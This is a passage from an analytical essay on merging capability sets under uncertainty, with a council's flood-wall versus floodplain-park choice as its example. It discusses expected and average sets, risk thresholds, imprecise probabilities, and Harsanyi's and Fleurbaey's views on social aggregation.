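Conversely, any vectors that satisfy the ordering constraint lie on some rising path. Following that path as far as is feasible in each state gives an average at least as high as theirs. The expected capability set is therefore the Pareto frontier of all these integrals.

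To get (2, 5) in the two-state example, take a path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) and then straight up to (2, 7). The household can reach everything up to (2, 3) in both states, so the first part counts in full. It can reach the rest only in state 1, which has a probability of 0.5:

1 × (2, 3) + 0.5 × (0, 4) = (2, 5)

No rising path passes through both (2, 7) and (7, 2), so (4.5, 4.5) never appears.

The expected set suits a household that decides in advance how health and income should rise together, then goes as far along that path as the state allows. A household that needs equal amounts of both moves up the diagonal and reaches (3, 3) in both states. One that cares only about health moves along the health axis and averages 5. A household that adds up its scores doesn't follow any such path, because it takes whichever good is plentiful in each state.

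The averaging method of Tu and colleagues is exact for the household on the diagonal, just as the average set is exact for linear households. They measure a vector's distance along a ray by dividing each of the vector's scores by the ray's matching proportion and taking the lowest result. A household that needs health and income in the ray's proportions ranks its options by this same number. The average distance is therefore what the household gets on average, provided that their reference point is zero.

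### What attainment probabilities leave out

Since every integral uses only attainment probabilities, two acts with the same attainment probabilities have the same expected set, even though their outcomes can differ greatly. Suppose two states are equally likely, and an act offers a choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in state 1 but only (0, 0) in state 2. The household can reach each of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with probability 0.5, as it can under *f*, so both acts have the expected set (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). But *f* always gives the household one of the two goods, while the other act gives it nothing half the time. If the household adds up its scores, it averages 1 under *f* and 0.5 under the other act.

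The missing information is the probability that the household can reach at least one of several vectors. Under *f*, it is certain to reach (1, 0) or (0, 1), while under the other act the probability of reaching either is only 50%. With these probabilities, the council could calculate the correct expected value for any household whose values start at zero, by adding up the probability of reaching a value of at least *t* over all levels of *t*. The attainment probabilities of single vectors are enough only if reaching a value of at least *t* requires reaching one particular vector or one that dominates it, as it does for a household that needs fixed proportions.

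### When a better state becomes more likely

As an earlier example suggested, moving probability to a better state can make the average set worse only if the better state's dominated region is not convex.

To prove this, let the worse state have probability *p* and the better one probability *q*, and move an amount *c* from the worse to the better. Take any plan that uses *b* in the worse state and *b′* in the better one. The better state's dominated region contains both vectors. If it is convex, it also contains their mixture

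*b″* = (*cb* + *qb′*) / (*c* + *q*)

Now use *b″* in the better state and keep *b* in the worse one. The two states contribute

(*p* − *c*)*b* + (*q* + *c*)*b″* = (*p* − *c*)*b* + *cb* + *qb′* = *pb* + *qb′*

which is what they contributed before. The choices in all other states stay the same, so the new average set still covers every point of the old one. The worse state's set can have any shape.

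Moving probability to the better state never lowers the average best value of a household with linear tastes, whatever the shape of the sets, because its best value is at least as high in that state. The failure in the average set therefore affects only households with non-linear tastes.

Convexity is reasonable when people can divide their time or money freely, for example between overtime and exercise, but less so for choices such as a school or a flat. Fayard and colleagues say that convex sets arise from their earlier model of Alice and Bob, but the all-or-nothing activities in that model can leave gaps in the set. In the walking example, the resident can reach (5, 6) and (7, 4), but no walk gives her the midpoint (6, 5) or anything better.

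The average set also depends on how finely the analyst describes the states. In the earlier example, state 1 offers only (0, 1), while state 2 offers both (0, 1) and (1, 0). When the probability of state 2 rose to 0.75, the average set no longer contained (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the analyst now splits state 2 into three equally likely versions, say by the day of the week on which a flood starts. The household can plan to choose (1, 0) in two of them and (0, 1) in the third, so the average set contains (0.5, 0.5) again, although the household's options have not changed.

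Random set theory covers the limiting case. Molchanov and Mühlemann note that the average of a bounded random set is convex if the probability space is "non-atomic", which means that every event can be split into less likely ones. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls this the convexification property. Splitting states also explains the shopper's basket of 3 apples and 3 carrots, which is in the average set only because the analyst counts two identical stalls as two states. The expected capability set does not change when an analyst splits states, because the attainment probabilities stay the same. This is an advantage for a council whose list of states is partly arbitrary.

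### How new is the problem?

Fayard and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, how to compute an expected Pareto frontier is an open question. But mathematicians and economists have studied closely related questions for decades, and the average capability set is a standard object under another name.

In random set theory, a selection is a rule that picks one member of the set in each state, as the household's plan does. The Aumann expectation, or selection expectation, is the set of averages of all selections. It equals the average capability set when there are finitely many states and the capability sets are finite, or closed and bounded. Econometricians use it when data narrow a quantity down to a range instead of a single number. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) uses its link with support functions to make statistical calculations practical.

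Hamel and Löhne (2024), in *Multiple stage stochastic linear programming with multiple objectives*, study the problem closest to the council's. A decision maker with several objectives makes one choice before the state is known and another afterwards. For each first choice, Hamel and Löhne take the set of results that the second choice can reach in each state, and average these sets across states, weighted by probability. They then look for first choices whose average set is not contained in another first choice's larger average set.

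Their example is a newspaper seller who wants to earn more and work less. She makes €2.50 on each copy of one paper and takes a minute to sell it, so 100 copies earn her €250 in 100 minutes. A second paper costs her €2 a copy, and the publisher refunds unsold copies in full. If she also buys 100 copies of the second paper, she can return them all and still earn €250 in 100 minutes, or sell them at a profit of €3 each and earn €550 in total, which takes about 267 minutes on average. A method that compares only the planned results treats the two purchases as equal. Comparing capability sets favours the larger purchase, because that purchase leaves her free to change her mind about how much her time is worth.

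Hamel and Löhne take this idea of flexibility from Kreps. They also partly support Fayard and colleagues by noting that there is little literature on problems with several objectives and a second choice. Their sets are convex because they come from linear programmes, so they avoid the average set's failure when the probabilities change.

Economists have also studied acts that lead to a set of options in each state. In *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, Nehring (1999) combines Savage's axioms with Kreps's uncertainty about future tastes. He shows when a person ranks such acts by the utility of the best available option, averaged over states and possible tastes. His key axiom expresses a preference for "more opportunities in expectation". A natural measure of this is the probability of having at least one option from a given group, which the expected set leaves out. In a working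 paper, *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, Nehring allows that people may instead prefer larger sets because they value freedom for its own sake.

*Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) uses similar acts to give the probabilities in Kreps's formula a definite meaning. The model takes the probabilities of the states as given and lets the probability of each taste depend on the state. Choices between acts then determine the probabilities of the tastes in each state, if those choices satisfy one further axiom. A council could in principle learn from such choices how likely residents are to care more about health after a flood.

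Attainment probabilities come from engineering, where Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca developed them to judge search algorithms that involve chance, as *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Surrogate Functions of Pareto Frontiers* (2015) explains. The attainment function gives the probability that one run of an algorithm finds a result at least as good as a given vector, and engineers estimate it by running the algorithm many times. *Quantifying uncertainty on Pareto fronts with Gaussian Process conditional simulations* (Binois, Ginsbourger and Roustant, 2015) adapted the Vorob'ev mean to Pareto frontiers, and *Stochastic Multi-objective Optimization on a Budget* (2017) applied it to the design of a wire-drawing process.

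In the engineering work on simulations, there is one true frontier, which engineers don't know because these simulations are too demanding to run many times. Their methods therefore don't need to model what someone would choose in each state. A household, by contrast, faces different options in different states and chooses after it learns which state has occurred. A council should not expect the engineering methods to predict those choices.

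None of these works uses the ordering constraint, so the expected capability set seems to be new. But the problem of averaging sets is older than Fayard and colleagues suggest, and the earlier solutions are good enough that the new one needs a better defence than six properties that other rules share.

### Scoring before or after averaging

Nehring's rule scores each state's set and then averages the scores, whereas Fayard and colleagues average the sets first. The proof above shows that the order makes no difference for a linear household and the average set, but it can matter with other measures.

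In the two-state example, the dominated region has an area of 18 in each state, so the expected area is also 18. The expected set has the same area, since its strips add up to 2 × 5 + 1 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 18. The average set has a larger area, 23.25, because it also covers points such as (4.5, 4.5).

The area of the expected set does not always equal the expected area. If an act gives (1, 1) or (3, 3) with equal probability, the areas are 1 and 9, so the expected area is 5. Both merged sets are (2, 2), with an area of 4.

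Scoring first makes the council favour risk in this case. It would prefer the gamble between (1, 1) and (3, 3), whose average area is 5, to a certain (2.2, 2.2), whose area is 4.84, even though the certain result is better than the gamble's average on both dimensions. This happens because doubling both scores quadruples the area. With five dimensions, doubling every score multiplies the volume by 32, so the bias is much stronger. The council can correct it by averaging the square roots of the areas, or the fifth roots of the volumes with five dimensions. The gamble then scores 2, the same as a certain (2, 2).

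The expected area also depends only on attainment probabilities, because it is their sum over all being-vectors. In the two-state example, the household can always reach a region with an area of 9, and can reach a further area of 18 in one state or the other, so the expected area is 9 × 1 + 18 × 0.5 = 18. It therefore cannot distinguish *f* from the act that gives nothing half the time, and both have an expected area of zero.

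A council that picks the act with the largest Vorob'ev mean is scoring the sets by area before averaging, even though the Vorob'ev mean seems to average the sets first. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* points out that maximising the size of the Vorob'ev mean amounts to maximising the expected area, since the two are meant to be equal. When no threshold makes them equal, Tu and colleagues' definition uses the smallest available set whose area is at least the expected area. In the two-state example, that set is the union of the two regions, whose area exceeds the expected area, so the two maximisations are no longer equivalent.

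Binois and colleagues also use the Vorob'ev deviation, the average area that lies in either the proposed set or the true set but not both. In the two-state example, the deviation is 9 for the expected set and 13.25 for the average set, so the expected set is closer, on average, to what the household can do in each state. But the deviation is also 9 for the guaranteed set and for the union, so it gives no reason to prefer the expected set to either of them.

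For the wall and the park, the order hardly matters:

| Act | Expected area | Area of the average set | Area of the expected set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flood wall | 41.2 | 42.24 | 41.2 |
| Floodplain park | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.72 |

The park leads on all three figures. The two merged sets also agree closely for linear households. If the weights on health and income add up to 1, the expected set understates what such a household gets from the wall by at most 0.035 points, and it is exact for the park. Under either set, the household prefers the park if its weight on health is above about 0.36, and the wall if it is lower. The ordering constraint has little effect here because a flood tends to lower health and income together. It would matter far more for an act that made up for lost income with better health.

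## What can be done when an average hides the risk or the probabilities are unknown?

Both ways of merging capability sets average over the states, so they can give the same result for a safe act and a risky one. Suppose act *c* gives (0.5, 0.5) for certain and act *g* again gives (1, 1) or (0, 0) at equal odds. The two acts have the same expected capability set, (0.5, 0.5), and the same average set. Only their guaranteed sets differ. A guaranteed set contains what a household can reach in every state, which is (0.5, 0.5) under *c* but only (0, 0) under *g*.

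The tie is not always a mistake. If the scores are utilities, the household has already judged that 0.5 on either dimension is exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 1, so it can prefer one act to the other only because of how it values the two dimensions in combination. Under the earlier multiplicative utility function, *g* has a utility of 0.5 whether *k₁* and *k₂* are both 0.6 or both 0.4, but *c* has 0.55 in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

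If the scores measure only value, the tie between *c* and *g* hides the risk in *g*, which most households would mind. Fayard and colleagues suggest, as a possible extension, considering only risk-averse utility functions. Every such function ranks *c* at least as high as *g*, because *c* gives *g*'s average for certain.

### Is insecurity itself a disadvantage?

In *Disadvantage* (2007), the philosophers Wolff and de-Shalit treat risk and insecurity as a central part of being badly off. They revise the capability approach to say that people should have a "genuine opportunity for secure functioning". In *On Fertile Functionings*, they explain that people care about sustaining a level of functioning over time and about being free from the worry of constant risk. Nussbaum accepts the idea with qualifications and calls it "capability security".

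Annual averages are a poor guide to whether a household can sustain a level over time. Under the park plan, a household has an 80% chance of a dry year, but only about an 11% chance of ten dry years in a row if floods in different years are independent. The council could account for this by treating whole decades as states.

Whether insecurity is bad in itself is harder to settle. *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (Herington 2019) describes three women who live outwardly identical lives from age 30 to 40 and then die in a car accident. Carol is healthy, but Ava and Bao each have a heart defect with a 30% chance of killing them in any year, which gives each about a 3% chance of surviving the decade. Ava knows about her defect, while a laboratory error has convinced Bao that she is healthy.

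Ava's fear makes her life worse. Herington denies that Bao's life is also worse than Carol's, though many people think it is. In his view, a person's belief about her probability of keeping a good and her feeling of calm can contribute directly to her well-being, but the actual probability cannot. Bao may want to be safe, but it is hard to see how satisfying a desire benefits someone who never finds out that it was satisfied. If Bao knew everything, including that the defect would never harm her, she would have little reason to mind it. Another argument is that people need security to make reasonable plans, but Herington replies that planning depends on what they believe about their risks.

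Herington judges lives after they have ended, but he agrees that anyone choosing beforehand has a strong reason to prefer Carol's life. The council also has to choose beforehand, and its calculation already includes the actual risk of a flood through the probabilities. The probabilities don't cover worry and abandoned plans, which harm households even in dry years.

### Acceptable and tolerable risk

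The council could set minimum levels and ask how likely households are to fall below them, instead of averaging. In *The Acceptability and the Tolerability of Societal Risks*, Murphy and Gardoni (2007) propose two thresholds for judging hazards such as floods and earthquakes. Ideally, people should never fall below the acceptable level. In an emergency, they may fall below it if the loss is temporary and reversible, but they should never fall below the tolerable level, even briefly. For shelter, the acceptable level is a permanent and adequate home. Temporary housing is tolerable just after a disaster but not for a long stay, and homelessness is never tolerable.

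Regulators usually apply the term "tolerable risk" to activities whose benefits make them worthwhile but whose possible harms require specific measures, as Bouder explains in *Governing Risk Tolerability*. Under Murphy and Gardoni's definition, by contrast, large benefits don't make homelessness tolerable.

Murphy and Gardoni first add up indicators of the different capabilities and compare the total with the sum of the thresholds. They recognise that a high level of one capability could then hide a shortfall in another. If the council required 5 for health and 5 for income, for example, a household with (9, 1) would pass. They therefore offer a second version with a separate threshold for each capability. If *Cⱼ* is the level of capability *j* after the hazard, *aⱼ* the acceptable level and *mⱼ* the tolerable level, then:

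- The probability of an acceptable result is *P*(*Cⱼ* ≥ *aⱼ* for every *j*).
- The probability of an intolerable result is *P*(*Cⱼ* < *mⱼ* for at least one *j*).
- The remaining probability belongs to results that are tolerable if they are temporary and reversible.

The analyst calculates these probabilities for each size of hazard, weights them by the chance of that hazard, and adds the results. Suppose the annual chance is 15% for a small flood and 5% for a severe one, and a household has a 10% chance of falling below the tolerable level in a small flood and an 80% chance in a severe one. The total annual risk is 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 5.5%, and severe floods account for nearly three-quarters of it.

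With capability sets, the household must be able to meet all the thresholds with the same option, so the relevant figure is the attainment probability of the threshold vector. Suppose the tolerable level is (4, 4). In a flood year under the park plan, the household can choose (4, 3) or (2, 5), so it can reach 4 for health or 4 for income, but not both. An analyst who checked each dimension separately would call this tolerable, although the park plan has a 20% chance of an intolerable year. With the wall, the household can meet both thresholds every year.

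Murphy and Gardoni leave it to democratic processes to set the thresholds and the acceptable probability of missing them. But they also object to letting the public decide which risks are acceptable, because people misperceive risks and change their answers when the same risk is presented differently. They would reconcile these positions by saying that democracy means informed deliberation within a framework of rights, not a poll of unformed opinions. Residents can discuss what counts as adequate shelter without estimating probabilities, but they have to consider probabilities when they decide whether a 1% risk of homelessness is small enough.

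### Dimension, constraint or risk-averse scale?

The council could add security as a third dimension, scored as the probability of reaching at least 0.5 on both of the others. Suppose one act gives (1, 1) on the original dimensions with probability 0.9 and (0, 0) otherwise, while another gives (0.86, 0.86) for certain. If the scores are utilities and all dimensions have equal weight, the risky act is better without the security score, with an expected total of 1.8 against 1.72. Adding the security score puts the safe act ahead, with 2.72 against 2.7. But the 10% risk had already lowered the risky act's averages, so the security score counts it a second time.

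Worry is different because it is a consequence of the act. If the fear of floods lowers a household's health by half a point every year, the council should subtract half a point in both columns of its table. But it should first check how it obtained the utilities, because people who answer questions about gambles may already be allowing for the dread of waiting for the result.

A constraint, such as a 1% limit on the risk of falling below (4, 4), doesn't count the risk twice, because it adds nothing to the scores. However, it doesn't account for how far people fall. It would rule out an act with a 2% chance of (3.9, 3.9) but allow one with a 1% chance of (0, 0). It would also rule out an act with a 1.1% risk, however good the act is in other respects.

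The third possibility is a risk-averse scale. If the scores are values and the council replaces them with their square roots, *c* scores about 0.71 on each dimension and *g* scores 0.5. The new scores reflect both the size and the probability of a loss. But because each dimension has its own scale, *g* gets the same scores as *f*, which gives (1, 0) or (0, 1). The scores also leave out worry unless the council scores it separately.

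The most defensible combination is to use utilities for ordinary risks and to count worry and disrupted plans as consequences. The council can then reserve constraints for a few losses, such as homelessness, that the town will not accept in exchange for any other gain.

### Choosing without probabilities

So far the council has known how likely a flood is. *Extending the combined use of Scenarios and Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Ram, 2012) describes "deep uncertainty" as disagreement about how to model a system, which probabilities to use or how to value the consequences. Climate change could leave the council in this position, because past floods may no longer be a reliable guide to future ones.

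Dominance in every state needs no probabilities, but it does not rank the wall against the park, or *c* against *g*.

Under a less demanding test, an act passes if no other act dominates it in any state. *Characterization of Highly Robust Solutions in Multi-Objective Programming in Banach Spaces* (2025) studies a version for single outcomes and calls a solution "highly robust efficient" if it is on the Pareto frontier in every scenario. When the test is applied to capability sets, the wall passes because the park doesn't dominate it in either kind of year, and the park fails because the wall dominates it in flood years. But an act that offered only (0, 7.1) in dry years and (0, 6.1) in flood years would also pass, because neither the wall nor the park matches its income. Neither *c* nor *g* would pass, since each dominates the other in one state.

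Maximin chooses the act with the best worst case. Applied to guaranteed sets, it chooses *c* over *g*. It also chooses the wall, which guarantees (5, 6) and (6, 4), over the park, which guarantees (4, 3) and (2, 5). It would still choose the wall if the town flooded once in a thousand years. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models that economists use for climate policy, finds that maximin is often too conservative.

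With several dimensions, the guaranteed set can also make the worst case look worse than it is. Act *f* guarantees only (0, 0), so maximin ranks it below an act that gives (0.1, 0.1) for sure. Yet a household that adds up its scores would get 1 from *f* in every state and only 0.2 from the other act. The guaranteed set leaves out the household's freedom to choose a different kind of life in each state. If the council knows the household's tastes, it should find the household's best option in each state and then compare acts by the worst of those results.

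Minimax regret takes account of missed opportunities. An act's regret in a state is the gap between its value and that of the best act in that state, and the council chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. The household that adds up its scores gives these results:

| Act | Dry year | Flood year | Largest regret with two acts | Largest regret with a marina |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
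| Flood wall | 12 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Floodplain park | 14 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Marina | 17 | 0 | not offered | 11 |

The wall is the better of the two original acts. If someone proposes a marina that is excellent in dry years and worthless in flood years, the park becomes the best choice, even though the marina has by far the largest regret. A council that uses this rule therefore has to be careful about which acts it considers.

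Calculating regret also requires a single number in each cell, and so an assumption about tastes. That assumption matters little here, because the wall's largest regret is no higher than the park's for any household whose weights add up to 1. The two are equal only for a household that cares about health alone. But if the council takes the worst case over tastes as well as states, both acts have a maximum regret of 2, and the wall no longer has an advantage.

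The review of climate models describes a study by Iverson (2012) that applied regret both to uncertain weights on growth and the environment and to uncertain climate sensitivity and damage. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes related methods that guard against the worst case over sets of weights or utility functions, including one by Haskell and colleagues that covers risk preferences and probabilities together. Ram instead converts regret on all criteria into an equivalent cost, which makes strategic options easy to compare but brings back the prices that the capability approach was meant to avoid.

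### Sets of probabilities

The council usually knows something about the chance of a flood even if it can't name an exact figure, so it can work with a set of probability distributions. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) calls such a set a credal set if it is closed and convex. The lower expectation is the lowest average that any distribution in the set gives, and the upper expectation is the highest. With two states, the set is a range for one probability.

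Suppose the probability *p* of *g*'s good state lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected set of *g* is (*p*, *p*), which runs from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.7). Some comparisons with certain acts survive the change and others do not:

| Certain act | Comparison if *p* = 0.5 | Comparison for every *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.2, 0.2) | *g* is better | *g* is better |
| (0.4, 0.4) | *g* is better | No ranking |
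| (0.5, 0.5) | Tie | No ranking |
| (0.6, 0.6) | Certain act is better | No ranking |
| (0.8, 0.8) | Certain act is better | Certain act is better |
| (0.9, 0.1) | No ranking | No ranking |

Act *g* remains better than a certain act that scores below 0.3 on both dimensions, and worse than one that scores above 0.7 on both. When *p* is fixed at 0.5, dominance ranks *g* against half of all certain acts with scores between 0 and 1. When *p* can take any value in the range, the share falls to 18%. Knowing a household's tastes can restore some comparisons. If the household puts a weight of 0.8 on the first dimension, (0.9, 0.1) has a weighted score of 0.74 and is better than *g* for every *p* in the range.

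The requirement that every probability in the set agree comes from the economist Truman Bewley. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that this requirement leaves decision makers undecided. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) discusses a permissive version, in which one act is at least as good as another if even one probability in the set supports it. This version ranks more pairs, but its rankings can be inconsistent. For example, a certain (0.6, 0.6) is at least as good as *g* if *p* is 0.3, and *g* is at least as good as a certain (0.65, 0.65) if *p* is 0.7, but (0.6, 0.6) is plainly worse than (0.65, 0.65).

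The council could instead use the lower expectation and treat *g* as (0.3, 0.3). It would then prefer a guaranteed (0.4, 0.4) over *g*. This rule is a milder form of maximin, and the two are identical if *p* can be anything from 0 to 1.

With several objectives, the worst probability for one may be the best for another. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026), a paper on machine learning, extends Pareto dominance to sets of distributions by giving each objective its own worst case. A simple version would score *f* at (0.3, 0.3), because its first dimension does worst when *p* is 0.3 and its second when *p* is 0.7. Act *g* gets the same score. But the two averages of *f* always add to 1, whereas those of *g* can add to as little as 0.6. Taking each dimension's worst case separately therefore misses the protection *f* offers against both averages being low at once.

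Fayard and colleagues leave sets of distributions to future work. With two states, if one of their expected sets covers a being-vector at both ends of a range of probabilities, it covers the vector everywhere in between. To see why, take the average that covers the vector at each end. If either average uses the higher being-vector in the state that becomes more likely towards the middle of the range, moving inwards raises that average, so it still covers the vector. Otherwise, coverage at one end implies that the household can match the vector in one state, and coverage at the other end implies the same for the other state. The vector is then in the guaranteed set, and the expected set covers it at every probability.

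The average set lacks this property. If an act offers (1, 0) or (0, 1) in both states, its average set contains (0.7, 0.3) when *p* is 0.3 and when *p* is 0.7, but nothing that matches it when *p* is 0.5. Checking only the two ends would wrongly suggest that the act covers (0.7, 0.3) at every probability between them. When each state gives a single outcome, checking the ends is enough because the average changes linearly with *p*.

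The choice of rule also affects how much the council should pay for a better forecast. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) derives a separate value of information for each decision rule. Suppose the flood probability is either 0.2 or 0.4, and a study could find out which. For the household that adds up its scores, the wall averages 11.8 at the lower probability and 11.6 at the higher, while the park averages 12.6 and 11.2. A council that chooses the option with the best worst-case average builds the wall, which averages at least 11.6. The study would not raise that minimum, so it is worth nothing under this rule. A council that minimises its largest regret chooses the park, because the park's average is at most 0.4 below that of the better option, while the wall's can be 0.8 below. The study would reduce this council's largest regret from 0.4 to zero.

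### Looking for the conditions in which a policy fails

In robust decision making, analysts simulate each policy under many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it does badly, without first agreeing on probabilities. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes the aim as finding policies that do well across a wide range of futures rather than the best policy for one. In scenario discovery, analysts and local people use a computer to identify the combinations of inputs that make a proposed policy perform worse than its alternatives.

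For the town, the search is small enough to do by hand:

| Household cares about | The park is better on average if the flood probability is |
| --- | --- |
| Income only | never low enough |
| Health and income equally | below 0.33 |
| Health only | below 0.5 |

The council no longer has to agree on an exact probability. A household that weights health and income equally only needs to know whether floods will come more or less often than one year in three. The council could also build the park now, reserve land for a wall and decide in advance which flood forecast would lead it to build the wall. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) develops this kind of plan.

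These methods can also handle disagreement about which model to use. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies robust decision making to many climate-economy models without assigning them probabilities, and finds that the robust policy is to cut emissions faster. Climate modellers often analyse uncertainty but rarely use the results to design robust policies, according to *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025).

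Analysts often summarise the simulations by the share of futures in which an act does best, but this share depends on which futures they include. If the flood probabilities are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5, the park is better for the equal-weight household in 58% of futures. If the range extends to 0.9, the share falls to 29%. Choosing the futures therefore has the same effect as assigning probabilities without defending them. A table of break-even points doesn't have this problem.

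Simulations with capability sets take more computation. With two acts, 1,000 futures and 20 types of household, the analyst has to compute 40,000 frontiers instead of as many single outcomes. The analyst must then score each frontier to say which act did better, unless one set dominates the other. The simplest score, and perhaps the most practical, is whether the household can reach the thresholds that the town has agreed on. To compute it, the analyst solves only one feasibility problem for each set and doesn't need to trace the frontier or assume how the household trades health against income.

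## How should results for different citizens be combined?

The council has so far compared the wall and the park for one household at a time. A town has many households, and a list of their expected capability sets doesn't show whether they do well in the same state or in different ones. Suppose Alice and Bob face two equally likely states, and each policy gives each of them a single being-vector per state:

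| Policy | State 1 | State 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite fortunes | Alice (1, 1), Bob (0, 0) | Alice (0, 0), Bob (1, 1) |
| Shared fortunes | Both (1, 1) | Both (0, 0) |
| Equal halves | Both (0.5, 0.5) | Both (0.5, 0.5) |
| Alice favoured | Alice (1, 1), Bob (0, 0) | Alice (1, 1), Bob (0, 0) |

Alice and Bob each have the expected set (0.5, 0.5) under the first three policies. But the opposite fortunes policy always leaves one of them with everything and the other with nothing, while shared fortunes and equal halves never create inequality.

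Fayard and colleagues combine citizens' results by averaging their capability sets within each state. This distinguishes shared fortunes from the other two policies, because its average is (1, 1) in one state and (0, 0) in the other. But opposite fortunes and equal halves both average (0.5, 0.5) in each state. A council with only the expected sets and these averages could still miss that opposite fortunes always ends in inequality and equal halves never does. To see this difference, it has to keep each citizen's result for each state.

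### Chances or results

A council can compare people's prospects before anyone knows the state (ex ante) or what people end up with (ex post). The "opposite fortunes" policy is equal ex ante, but ex post it is as unequal as the policy that always favours Alice.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, discuss a case from Adler and Sanchirico in which the two approaches recommend different policies. The first policy gives Alice a utility of 3 and Bob a utility of 1 for certain. The second gives 4 to one of them and 0 to the other, with equal probability. The second policy offers equal prospects, since each person's expected utility is 2, but it always leaves a larger gap between them. Adler and Sanchirico would choose the first, because they think policymakers should care about "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

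### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that three modest-looking assumptions leave no room for caring about how utility is distributed:

1. Each citizen ranks acts by expected utility.
2. The council does too.
3. The council follows the citizens when they are unanimous. If they are all indifferent between two acts, so is the council, and if some prefer one act and nobody prefers the other, the council prefers it as well. This is the Pareto principle.

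The council's utility must then be a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities, *W* = *a₁U₁* + … + *aₙUₙ* + *b*, with positive weights.

To see why, suppose that in the four policies (1, 1) has a utility of 1 for either person, (0.5, 0.5) a utility of 0.5 and (0, 0) a utility of 0. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between opposite fortunes and equal halves, so the council must be indifferent too. But a council that cared about equality would prefer equal halves in both states, and therefore overall. It has to give up either its concern for equality or one of the assumptions.

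The theorem doesn't require the weights to be equal. Harsanyi argued for equal weights separately, by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the society, with that person's preferences. Such an observer would rank policies by average utility. Rawls objected to treating ignorance as equal odds. Mongin and Pivato add that someone who sets aside all her own preferences has given up much of her identity, so it is unclear who is making the judgement.

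Sen's main objection is that a utility function built from a person's choices between gambles represents those choices but need not measure how well off the person is. If the analyst cubes all of a person's expected utilities, they still rank every gamble as that person does, but cubing can change which total is higher. Utilities of 0.6 for both Alice and Bob give a higher total than 0.9 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob, by 1.2 to 1.1. After both people's utilities are cubed, the second total is higher, by 0.74 to 0.43. Mongin and Pivato accept the logic but point out that it shows only that these utilities might not measure welfare. Further assumptions could establish that they do, but each would need its own defence.

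Unanimity is also less persuasive when people disagree about the probabilities. Suppose one of two neighbourhoods will gain 20 from a plan and the other will lose 25, and each believes it has a 60% chance of being the one that gains. Each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, so both support the plan, although the town is certain to lose 5 in total. Mongin (2017) calls this spurious unanimity and argues that the council is not bound by agreement without shared reasons. The council can avoid this problem by using the same flood forecast for everyone.

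### Diamond's objection

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's sum does not reflect whether each person has a fair chance. Opposite fortunes and always favouring Alice both give a total utility of 1 in every state, so the two policies tie under equal weights. Diamond would choose opposite fortunes because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

Harsanyi replied that a council should be as rational as anyone else, which for him meant maximising expected utility. Sen answered that this assumes the point in dispute. Harsanyi also argued, more interestingly, that a "great lottery of life" had already determined who would be Alice and who would be Bob, so a second lottery adds nothing. This seems unlikely to satisfy Bob, who can't benefit now from a chance he supposedly had before he was born.

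Fair chances raise a difficulty about timing. Once a coin toss has favoured Alice, her prospects are better than Bob's, so a council that wants equal prospects seems to have to toss again. Diamond's defenders reply that the council should measure prospects once, at the relevant time, and then keep to the result.

Another response is to count fairness as part of the result. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues that if losing a fair draw is better for Bob than being passed over, it should give him a higher utility, perhaps 0.1 instead of 0. A council that judges ex post would then prefer opposite fortunes to favouring Alice. To use this approach, the council must be able to value a lost chance, and Fleurbaey leaves the explicit rules for later research. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) return to the problem in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare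 Assessment*.

### Fleurbaey's case for judging final distributions

Fleurbaey first argues that equalising prospects leads to inconsistent judgements. He imagines two climate scenarios, one that harms people near the equator and benefits those at high latitudes, and one that does the reverse. Either would leave the world far more unequal than it would be without climate change. If no one's expected utility falls, a council that equalises prospects has to call climate change harmless, even though either scenario would be a disaster by the council's own standard.

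His second argument is that, under opposite fortunes, the council already knows how results will be distributed. The only thing it doesn't know is who will win, which an impartial council should ignore anyway. Alice and Bob are indifferent between this policy and equal halves only because neither of them knows who will win, and the eventual loser would much prefer equal halves if they knew. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) extend the argument to policies that slightly lower everyone's expected value but make those who end up worst off much better off. They illustrate this with a US task force's 2009 decision about mammograms.

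*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle of following unanimous prospects is not completely defined, because people's prospects can depend on how we name them. Suppose that either Alice or Bob will be lucky and the other unlucky, with equal chances. Alice and Bob then have equal prospects, but "the person who will be lucky" and "the person who will be unlucky" do not, although they are the same two people.

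For each state, Fleurbaey finds the utility level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. His own measure is the average of these levels over the states. If the council gives the worse-off person three times the weight of the better-off one, utilities of 1 and 0 are as good as 0.25 for both. The table compares this measure with three others. The ex ante measure applies the same three-to-one weights to expected utilities, and the square-root rule is a common way of judging ex post.

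| Policy | Average utility | Ex ante, three-to-one weights | Average square root of utility | Fleurbaey's measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite fortunes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shared fortunes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
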